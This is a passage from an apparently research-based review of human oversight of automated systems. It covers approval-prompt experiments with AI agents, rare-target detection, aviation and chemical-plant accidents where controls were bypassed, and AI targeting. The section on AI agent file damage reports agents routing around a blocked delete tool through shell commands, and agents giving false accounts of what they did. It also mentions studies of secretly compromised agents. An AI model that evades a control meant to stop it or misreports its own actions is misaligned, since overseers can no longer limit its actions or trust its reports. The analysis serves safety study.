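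People blocked 45% of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action. Showing the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. When the prompt also stated the combined consequence, people blocked 76%, but this last gain is uncertain because each group had only 20 people and the interval for the difference includes zero. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8% with the simplest prompt to 14% with the fullest, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take nearly two hours.

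Yan's participants also had little to do besides review the agent's actions. Their instructions included "Your job is to make decisions as it acts", and they had just answered questions about whether an assistant should read private messages or buy extras without being asked. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had programming to finish, and each prompt interrupted it.

People who are focused on a task can miss signs that an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to complete with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% of people who saw just a general warning at the start noticed anything odd, compared with 20% of those who had a constant reminder on screen and 25% of those who got an alert that stopped their work. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for these groups, but with either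 set of sizes, the difference between the reminder and the alert is too small to show that the alert worked better.

Supervisors can also help without noticing a problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, sometimes without identifying the manipulation.

### Missing what is rare

The experiments also differed in how often people had a reason to refuse. In Yan's study, 7 of 18 actions were excessive. In another, a tester who met the dangerous command after 50 harmless prompts had no reason to refuse any of the earlier ones.

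For decades, psychologists have studied people's tendency to miss rare targets, mainly with airport baggage and medical scans in mind. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

People could miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at telling them from harmless items (lower **sensitivity**), or because they demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter **criterion**). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The average may be too high, because smaller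 studies tended to report larger shifts. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%.

The same theory gives a rough test of whether rarity alone could explain the poor performance of Anthropic's testers. In its simplest form,

*share of dangerous requests blocked = Φ(d − k)*

*share of harmless requests blocked = Φ(−k)*

where d is sensitivity, k is the criterion, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The people in Yan's study who approved every action blocked 60% of the excess actions and 6% of the necessary ones, which gives a k of about 1.56 and a d of about 1.81.

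If Anthropic's testers had the same sensitivity and refused 3% of harmless prompts, about the overall refusal rate in real use, they should have blocked 47% of the dangerous commands. A stricter criterion for refusing could explain the observed 13.6% on its own only if they refused about one harmless prompt in 550. That is possible, and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the testers' refusal rate for harmless prompts. If the rate was higher than one in 550, the testers must also have been worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, perhaps because they couldn't understand the commands or didn't read them. The calculation is crude because it treats each group as one average person and compares very different tasks.

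Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every answer whether it was right. Programmers seldom get such explicit feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. But an approved command that runs without trouble may also serve as feedback.

Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more. A majority vote improves accuracy only when each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

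For reviewers as weak as Anthropic's testers, the voting rule makes a large difference. If three people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, a majority vote would catch 5%, while letting any one of them block a command would catch 36%. Letting any one of them block would also stop nearly three times as many harmless commands as a single reviewer would. The gain in dangerous commands caught would probably be smaller in practice, since reviewers who see the same stream of harmless prompts are likely to miss the same dangerous ones.

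Planting known targets has worked better than most remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 250 ordinary displays and gave feedback on the planted ones. In earlier studies, filming people or making them wait before answering had not removed the problem.

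The benefit was mostly limited to real targets that resembled the planted ones. If the same is true when people review AI agents' actions, planting fake requests to delete files might help them spot real deletions but do little to help them spot a command that leaks a password.

### How quickly attention fades

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how attention changes from one task to the next. They had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned the programmers in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

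The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. A visible failure seems to make people check more carefully, but a single success may be enough to undo this. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

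The programmers judged their own work poorly. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed, which is another reason to doubt surveys in which programmers say they review carefully. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Those who caught one defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught.

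The evidence on changes over months comes from observational records. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The submissions did not get shorter, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

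Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to show the largest drop in comments. But reviewers usually have less to criticise in code they approve, so comments would also fall if the agents had improved and the reviewers were as careful as ever. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. Counting the defects that reviewers let through early and late in the study would help distinguish the two explanations.

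## Accident investigations in aviation, industry and software

Accident investigators start from real damage, whereas experimenters plant or simulate dangerous actions. To decide whether a changed control contributed to the damage, investigators have to work out what would have happened if nobody had changed the control, and the surviving evidence limits how well they can do this.

### A takeoff warning without power

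Airliners can't fly safely at takeoff speed unless the pilots extend the flaps and slats, movable panels on the back and front edges of the wings. On the MD-80 family of jets, a warning sounds if the pilots push the throttles forward for takeoff while the flaps and slats are retracted. On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted, and the warning did not sound. The aircraft climbed about 48 feet, hit a light pole and crashed. The crash killed two people on the ground and 154 of the 155 people on board. The only survivor from the aircraft was a four-year-old girl.

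In its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilots' failure to use the taxi checklist, which would have reminded them to set the flaps. It listed the warning's failure to sound as a contributing factor. With the flaps and slats set, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by at least 400 feet, so a warning that made the pilots stop and set them would almost certainly have prevented the crash.

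The cockpit recording helped the investigators explain why the takeoff warning was silent. The MD-82 has two stall alarms that both say "stall" and produce an echo when they work together, but the recording contained only one voice. The missing alarm shared a power supply with the takeoff warning, and the warning unit worked perfectly when the investigators installed it in another aircraft. By elimination, they concluded that the current had most probably stopped at one circuit breaker, a switch that cuts the power if a circuit overloads and that people can also open by hand.

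Someone might have opened the breaker on purpose, it might have tripped without the pilots noticing, or it might have looked closed while passing no current. The crash had damaged it too badly for investigators to tell which.

A deliberate bypass is possible because pilots might open this breaker to silence a nuisance alarm. But another pilot who rode in the cockpit on an earlier flight had heard the warning system working about two hours before the crash, and the last half-hour of cockpit sound contained no nuisance alarm. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had touched the breaker, but it could not rule out a deliberate bypass because the power supply also fed several other warnings, any of which might have annoyed the crew before the recording began.

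The evidence for a faulty breaker was at least as strong as the evidence for a workaround. Investigators found heavy tarnish on one of the breaker's contacts, and nearly every pilot who testified had at some time got a dead system working again by opening and closing its breaker. The Detroit accident shows what can happen when this warning is missing, but it is not an established case of a workaround.

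Pilots are supposed to call out when they are 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude, and an alarm sounds at 700 feet in case they forget. One witness, a professor at the University of Miami, had found that pilots often wait for the alarm before making the call. He gave this as a reason why a missing warning can do more harm than its designers expect. If pilots rely on a backup in this way, switching it off can remove the main defence.

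In September 1987, the manufacturer sent airlines a checklist change to help crews detect a failed takeoff warning system. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1988), the NTSB supported this but also asked for a change to the equipment. The warning unit's fault light came on only for faults inside the unit, not when the unit lost power, and the NTSB wanted it to come on in both cases. The checklist change is the weaker remedy, since the Detroit crew had crashed after neglecting a checklist.

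### An open breaker at Lanzarote

Twenty years later, on 5 June 2007, the crew of an MD-83 leaving Lanzarote, Spain, skipped the test of the takeoff warning and forgot to extend the flaps. The aircraft stalled just after takeoff and rolled about 60 degrees to each side before the pilots regained control. None of the 146 people on board were hurt. The Spanish investigation, *Report IN-022/2007* (2009), found that the warning was off because mechanics had left a circuit breaker open the night before.

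The mechanics opened this breaker to test the strobe lights, which flash only in flight. With the breaker open, many of the aircraft's systems behave as if it were airborne, so the strobes flash on the ground. The mechanics did not mean to disable the takeoff warning, but it works only on the ground, so opening the breaker turns it off too.

Boeing, which had taken over the design, called for this test every 450 flight hours. The mechanics did it at daily checks and at every service check, which took place every three days. An aircraft flying ten hours a day takes 45 days to reach 450 hours, so testing every three days gives mechanics 15 times as many chances to leave the breaker open. The extra tests were partly due to Boeing's instructions for the service check, which listed "external lights" without specifying which ones. The mechanics also did not use the tag and collar that the maintenance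 manual requires on any open breaker.

Maintenance staff forgot to close the breaker two nights in a row. After the first night, a different crew saw several fault lights while taxiing and turned back. The mechanics closed the breaker, and the flight left hours late. They blamed a damaged wire in the logbook, but later told investigators that no wire had been damaged and that they had written this to explain the delay. The false entry hid the mistake, and the next night's staff also forgot to close the breaker.

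The crew on 5 June saw the same fault lights at Madrid in the morning and again at Lanzarote, and continued both times. They did not inspect the breakers as the checklist required, though they might have missed the open one anyway. An open breaker shows a white band, but so many mechanics had handled this one that the band had turned grey. Even after the incident, the crew had some difficulty finding the breaker when they knew which one to look for.

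The evidence about the breaker is much firmer for Madrid than for Detroit, partly because of the flight data recorder. The recorder normally stays off while the aircraft is parked with its engines stopped and brake set. At Madrid it started as soon as the aircraft had power, which showed that the systems were already in flight mode. At Detroit it had stopped whenever the pilots set the parking brake, which helped the NTSB rule out this fault.

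The investigators gave the crew's lack of discipline with checklists as the cause and listed the maintenance practice as a contributing factor. That seems fair, since the open breaker only disabled the warning that should have alerted the pilots to their mistake with the flaps.

Afterwards, the airline told its crews how to recognise the open breaker and gave them the detailed checklists they had lacked. Boeing added an instruction to tag the breaker during the strobe test, and in 2009 it removed the external lights from the service check. The second change is likely to do more good, because mechanics no longer have a reason to open the breaker during the check and so can't forget to close it.

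### Guam's low-altitude alarm

Staff at Guam deliberately restricted an alarm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States and its territories, had software at its radar facility there that alerted controllers when an aircraft was dangerously low, so that they could warn the crew. On 6 August 1997, the software gave no alert before a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into high ground while approaching the airport. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died.

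The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) traces the restriction to March 1993, when staff prepared new settings to stop numerous nuisance alarms. The settings took effect in February 1995 and limited the alarm to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar, less than 4% of the area within 55 miles. The alarm was still running, but Guam is only about 30 miles long, so the ring lay over open sea, where there was no high ground to hit.

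The people at Guam reportedly agreed on the change with the FAA's regional office and its technical centre, as a temporary measure until someone found a better solution. Nobody documented the agreement, and it seems to have had no end date. An evaluation in July 1995 recorded that the alarm was inhibited, but the restriction stayed, and the next version of the software had the same settings when it came into use in April 1996. As in Vaughan's account of normalization, the restriction persisted even though some people knew about it.

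The NTSB named the restriction as a contributing factor. It found that the probable cause was the captain's poor handling of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. The alarm could have saved the aircraft only if a controller had noticed it and radioed the crew, and the crew had then climbed in time.

The controller might not have reacted quickly to the alarm. When the FAA restored it on 23 August, after adjusting its settings, it still produced an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, controllers would have heard about 16,000 between February 1995 and the crash. A fair comparison should therefore assume that controllers had learned to distrust the alarm, and that it would have given less protection than it would in a test.

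The FAA restored the alarm in a form it considered usable only 17 days after the crash, though it was still working to reduce the nuisance alarms two months later. Staff at Guam had been waiting for a better solution for more than four years. During that time, the restriction had stopped the nuisance alarms, which removed most of the pressure to find a better solution.

### A heater that could not reach the required temperature

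A bypass was more directly responsible for an explosion at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008. Two workers died, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, explains in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) how operators came to bypass the interlock that should have prevented the explosion.

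The plant made a pesticide called methomyl and destroyed the leftovers in a 4,500-gallon vessel of hot solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. At about 135 °C it breaks down as quickly as it enters the vessel, so it never builds up. In cooler solvent it can build up and then break down all at once. An interlock therefore kept the feed valve closed until the solvent was hot enough.

The original design had called for only 85 °C. When this proved too low, engineers added a heater, but more than one operator told the Board that it could raise the temperature only to about 130 °C, which was too low to satisfy the interlock. Some operators therefore bypassed the interlock once the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target and opened the valve by hand. The methomyl's own heat then brought the solvent up to temperature. They had done this at earlier start-ups without an explosion.

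Several operators who had bypassed the interlock blamed the heater. They had an obvious reason to do so, but their accounts agreed and the Board accepted them. The Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) states that managers knew of earlier bypasses. The control system required a password that operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass controls that were causing trouble.

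On the day of the explosion, staff were restarting the unit after a long shutdown while dealing with a new control system and many faults. They bypassed the interlock as before, but this time nobody had filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. Problems earlier in the process had also raised the methomyl in the feed from the usual 22% to as much as 40%. A second interlock should have kept the valve closed until the liquid was circulating, but programmers had left it bypassed.

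At about 6 p.m., 14 hours after the feed had started, the contents were at 60 to 65 °C. At earlier start-ups the solvent had been 5 to 10 degrees too cool, but now the vessel was at least 70 degrees too cool and full of concentrated methomyl. The interlock would have kept the valve closed in both situations, so when the operators switched it off to get past the small shortfall, they also lost their protection against the large one.

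Their experience then made the danger harder to recognise. When the temperature began to rise, the operator at the controls thought the heater was working, because this looked like a normal start-up. But a closed valve was keeping steam out of the heater, and all the heat was coming from the methomyl. The pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to check it. They were near the vessel when it exploded eight minutes after the alarm.

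The Board called the bypass a principal cause. The reasoning is simpler than at Guam, because a working interlock would have kept the methomyl out without anyone having to notice an alarm. The bypass also undermined the vessel's pressure relief system, which engineers had designed on the assumption that the interlocks would be active, so it was far too small for what happened.

The staff had other chances to prevent the explosion. Four laboratory samples taken over two days showed too much methomyl upstream of the vessel, but the people running the start-up did not review the results. The night shift did not tell the day shift that it had begun feeding the vessel, so the day shift did not take the sample the procedure required. The procedure was more than 1,000 pages long, and many operators said they did not rely on it.

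Telling operators to respect the interlock would have left them with a unit they could not start as designed. If 130 °C was safe, engineers could have lowered the setting and kept the interlock on. If it wasn't, the plant needed a better heater. Either way, the repeated bypasses were a sign to managers that something was wrong with the equipment or the setting.

Afterwards, the Board recommended that Bayer revise its procedures to cover all operations, including start-ups, and that West Virginia start its own programme to inspect chemical plants. Bayer also decided to stop using methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic ingredient of methomyl that it stored near the vessel. The Board's chairman welcomed the decision but understood that Bayer had made it for business reasons.

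### File damage by AI agents

When an AI agent deletes a programmer's files, usually no investigator reconstructs what happened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the largest collection of cases, relies on public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly complaints on the software site GitHub. Of its 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not been shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

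Blanket approval was a factor in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31. Six reports involved both, so the way users approved actions was a factor in 105. Mistakes by the model were a factor in 168, and failures in the surrounding software, such as filters that missed a dangerous command, were a factor in 218. Many of these controls would therefore have been weak even if no user had changed them.

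It is also uncertain how many of the 80 cases the missing prompts would have prevented. If every user had received a prompt, users would have stopped about 11 cases by refusing as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, or about 48 by refusing as often as the people in Yan's study who reviewed every action. The real number would have depended on how clear the prompts were and how attentive users were.

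A user of Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Like the operators at Bayer, the user had removed a control because it blocked a legitimate task, and it was still off when the agent did something quite different. Turning the protection back on after the clean-up might have saved the files.

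The control might also have failed, because agents can often reach the same result another way. In 77 reports, the software restricted the agent's built-in tools but not shell commands. In one of these, the control was on and blocked the built-in tool for deleting, so the agent used a shell command instead. Faulty quotation marks in the command caused it to wipe an entire drive.

Controls can also create pressure to switch them off. When a command fails in the sandbox, some products offer to run it again outside it. The researchers found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely. This resembles Bayer's heater problem because the control prevents ordinary work.

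These reports are weaker evidence than an official investigation. The agent is an unreliable source. Where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. The person reporting may also leave out a setting they regret changing. The totals don't show which product is safest either. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but the products have different numbers of users, and those users have different places to complain.

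No authority can require the companies to make changes after such a report the way aviation regulators can. The researchers responded by building a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. That would help with deletions, but not once an agent has leaked a password.

### The days nobody investigates

Investigators see a disabled control when something else has also gone wrong. Suppose crews forget the flaps on one takeoff in 100,000, and the takeoff warning is not working on one takeoff in 100. In ten million takeoffs, crews would forget the flaps 100 times. If a working warning always makes them stop, it would prevent 99 of those takeoffs, and one aircraft would take off without flaps.

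Investigators would then find in every such accident that the warning wasn't working, yet 99,999 of the 100,000 takeoffs without a working warning would have gone well. The accident record correctly shows that the warning is valuable, but it doesn't show that a flight without a working warning is likely to crash.

The Lanzarote aircraft had flown from Madrid that morning with the same breaker open and landed safely. The airline's staff also knew of other MD aircraft found with this breaker open that summer, after maintenance by different companies in several European countries. Without the incident at Lanzarote, the flight from Madrid would probably not have appeared in any safety study.

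Bayer's operators had a good record of start-ups, but it was short because the plant made methomyl for only a few months at a time. By the rule of thumb used for the Dutch nurses, even 20 start-ups without an explosion would be compatible with a risk as high as 15% each time. The record also came from different conditions, so it could not be used to estimate the risk of starting with an empty, unheated vessel.

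Blanket approval was a contributing factor in 80 of the 290 AI agent reports (28%), but that count alone doesn't show that it is dangerous. Usage records show that about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, so on these figures blanket approval is hardly more common in the reports than in ordinary use. This rough comparison doesn't show that blanket approval is safe either, because the figures cover different products and periods, 132 of the reports describe no confirmed harm, and people may choose bypass mode for less risky work.

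Hindsight is a separate problem, because people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. After the explosion, the rising temperature at Bayer looks like an obvious sign of a runaway reaction, but the operator thought the start-up was finally going to plan. A fair judgement has to rest on what the operator could have known at the time, which included the unread laboratory results but not the closed steam valve.

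Investigators can reduce both problems by looking at comparable cases that ended well. The Spanish investigators criticised the Lanzarote crew for ignoring the fault lights. Hindsight alone can't explain this criticism, because another captain had seen the same lights in the same aircraft the day before and turned back. After Guam, the FAA rechecked the low-altitude alarm at all 193 sites that had one and sent aircraft to test it at 23 of them. A test flight near Florence, South Carolina, where no crash had prompted a check, revealed a previously unknown area in which the alarm was inhibited.

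## Military accidents and the use of AI in targeting

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were making the day's first sweep of an area that the United States and its allies had closed to Iraqi aircraft to protect the Kurds who lived there. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other aircraft, was supposed to tell the fighter pilots which aircraft were in the area.

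Few accidents involving workarounds have been examined as thoroughly as the one covered in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress. An Air Force accident board had taken testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks. GAO's review drew on interviews with more than 160 people and found three deficiencies in the board's report.

### How the identification checks failed together

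The daily flight schedule should have informed the fighter pilots about the helicopters, but its entry for the helicopters' flying times read only "as required" because their missions changed at short notice. Leveson and colleagues recount that the head of an F-16 squadron had obtained the details himself, since his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and their squadron leader had not obtained the details. The operation's commander flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter flights at their briefings and assumed that every squadron had this information. The F-16 squadron's workaround protected its own pilots, but it also kept the commander, who was best placed to fix the problem, from noticing it.

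Electronic identification should also have helped. A fighter sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers. One mode used different codes inside and outside the closed area, and the Black Hawks were using the outside code while inside it. Other helicopter pilots told GAO that they routinely did this and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

The board's president attributed the lack of an answer in that mode to the wrong code. GAO disagreed because the settings the lead fighter pilot described for two of his attempts should have produced an answer whatever the code. The pilot also tried an encrypted mode, which showed a friendly answer for about a second and then nothing. Neither the board nor GAO could establish why. The helicopter crews' habit is a clear case of drift, but it may not have contributed to the accident.

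On the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the area and another handled those inside it. Crews did not normally hand helicopters over to the second controller. Leveson and colleagues think this routine developed because helicopters usually stayed near the border only briefly, which made two handovers seem inefficient. That day the helicopters flew much deeper into the area. The fighter pilots twice reported unknown aircraft, but nobody told them about the Black Hawks, although the AWACS had been receiving friendly signals from the helicopters for several minutes.

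The airborne commander, an officer on the AWACS, had the authority to stop an attack. The rules required pilots to report to him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, but these pilots did not. He could hear them talking to the controller and did not intervene, because he thought they had not yet committed to an attack. The board concluded that the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. They could therefore take his silence as reassurance, and he could take their failure to report the same way.

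The only remaining check was the pilots' visual identification. The lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two", by which he later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. The board thought the lead pilot had reasonably taken this as confirmation. A military judge who later investigated the charges against the wingman thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before he heard the reply, in which case the wingman's reply was not a check on the decision to attack.

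### Drift or indiscipline

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook concluded that everyone had behaved just as theory would predict. The missing handovers and the wrong code fit his account of practical drift well, since neither routine had caused obvious trouble before that day.

This explanation fits the fighter pilots less well. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an airborne commander who told them to break off an intercept. The director of flight operations then told the F-15 representative that the commander's word was final. Officials also told GAO about a rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only shootdown and were due in the area 10 to 15 minutes later. The reporting rule was meant to slow an attack, so a pilot hoping to shoot before the F-16s arrived had a reason to skip it.

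If the officials were right, the pilots bypassed a check they knew about. But the officials' supervision was also under investigation, which gave them a reason to emphasize the pilots' indiscipline. GAO could not confirm that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, had attended the meeting where the director gave his instruction. The board's legal adviser said that reporting to the airborne commander "may not have been common practice". Drift and ambition could both have contributed, because a rule is easier to ignore once it has lapsed.

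Nobody would have recognized the danger from the operation's safety record. Crews had flown more than 50,000 hours over 1,000 days without a major accident. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the Dutch nurses, that record is compatible with a risk as high as one accident per 17,000 hours, or about one a year at the rate these crews were flying.

### What the Air Force changed

Commanders began making changes within 24 hours. They tightened the rules for attacking helicopters, put the Black Hawks' flight times on the daily schedule, and required every aircraft to pass an encrypted identification check before entering the area. They also gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on the rotor blades.

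Most of these measures were simple, and one had been available for months. According to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, helicopter pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters kept locking their radar onto them. The pilots argued that they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters, but nothing changed until after the shootdown.

Other changes took far more work. An Air Force task force of over 120 people spent more than 30,000 hours looking for wider problems. The Air Force retrained and recertified every AWACS crew, and by August 1996 it had increased the number of crews from 28 to 40. Even so, a team assessing the operation in October 1995 made another 166 recommendations. Hundreds of changes came so quickly that nobody could tell which ones made the flights safer.

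### Patriot's automatic mode

The American Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces how the Army came to depend on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory and had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and radar contacts are harder to classify, so when the Army first fielded it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

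In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to handle each step, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and began to trust the automatic mode more than Hawley thought it deserved. In 1992 he urged caution on the people developing the system and its training, without success. He has some interest in showing that his prediction of trouble was right, but an official review of the 2003 losses supports much of his account.

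That review, by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriot faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 flights by allied aircraft.

On these numbers, the software could be nearly always right and still be dangerous to trust. It led to an allied aircraft being shot down on two of 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But only nine real missiles came within its reach, so two of the 11 targets it engaged (18%) were friendly. A crew that judged the software by how rarely it misread an aircraft would trust it far too much just before firing. The software may also have misread other aircraft that crews recognised in time, in which case its true error rate was higher.

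Crews had few other ways to identify an aircraft. The encrypted identification signal, the same kind that had given the F-15 pilot a one-second response in 1994, performed very poorly in 2003, as it had in many exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links to other radars were also weak, so a battery could receive very little information from outside.

### A second look that failed

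After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

The F-18 was shot down under this new arrangement. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing several batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

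Commanders had added the extra step as a check but left the automatic mode unchanged. In that mode, returning a launcher from standby to ready also released the shot, so an order to prepare became an order to fire. The check could have worked if the two actions had been separate, or if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode. Commanders had also accepted that a crew facing a real missile would lose some of its few seconds bringing a launcher back from standby.

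An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the board knew that the target was an F-18 and the officer did not.

### Reliance is not a workaround

Hawley writes that in both losses the Patriot crews did what they had been trained to do. They relied on the software as the Army intended, unlike a nurse who scans a barcode on a doorframe or an operator who bypasses an interlock. Following their training more strictly would therefore not have saved either aircraft. The Army itself had moved away from its 1984 guidance.

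*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that when armed forces buy software, contractors often hear from soldiers only near the end of development, when major changes are too expensive. In it, Hawley recalls that user tests found an early Patriot control panel so error-prone that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army had already spent the money and fielded the panel anyway.

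A third kind of gap appeared in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The computer's timing became less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long periods without restarting it. The crews did so, though not to get around an obstacle, and this was unsafe only because of the software fault.

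The argument about purchasing explains the Patriot accidents better than the helicopter shootdown. In the 1994 shootdown, several of the failed checks were procedures, and commanders started to change them the next day. Patriot's faults were harder to fix because the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which required new software, displays and training. Hawley points out, however, that the detailed steps of engaging a ballistic missile are too fast and complex for a person to carry out. More human control is therefore most practical against aircraft, which were also what Patriot hit by mistake.

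### Human checks on AI targeting

Newer software proposes targets using far more data than a radar supplies. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli military had used an AI system of that name to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army approved its use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

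At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 200 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking that each target was male would remove any women listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or whose civilian job produced similar phone records.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because the rules can require an independent examination that officers in practice complete in 20 seconds. Records of how long officers took and how many targets they rejected would help settle the matter. If the officers' account is right, their practice was closer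 to the Patriot crews' reliance than to a workaround, because the army had approved it.

Anonymous sources also described people catching errors. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that an Israeli intelligence officer had found a list of about 1,000 school students, titled "finals" in Arabic, attached to several people's profiles. This exam list was the only incriminating evidence in those files. In another case, software confused an Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher with the word for "payment". The person checking the translation missed this at first, and the officer noticed it only because he happened to be there. He found both mistakes by looking at the underlying material, which a 20-second check would hardly allow.

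The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data and marks possible targets. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. In the same report, soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then, and the officer's approval was not necessarily the last step before a strike. But on those figures, Maven saved time on a task that people did more accurately, so it is important that they use some of that time to look for its mistakes.

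### Soldiers who change their tools

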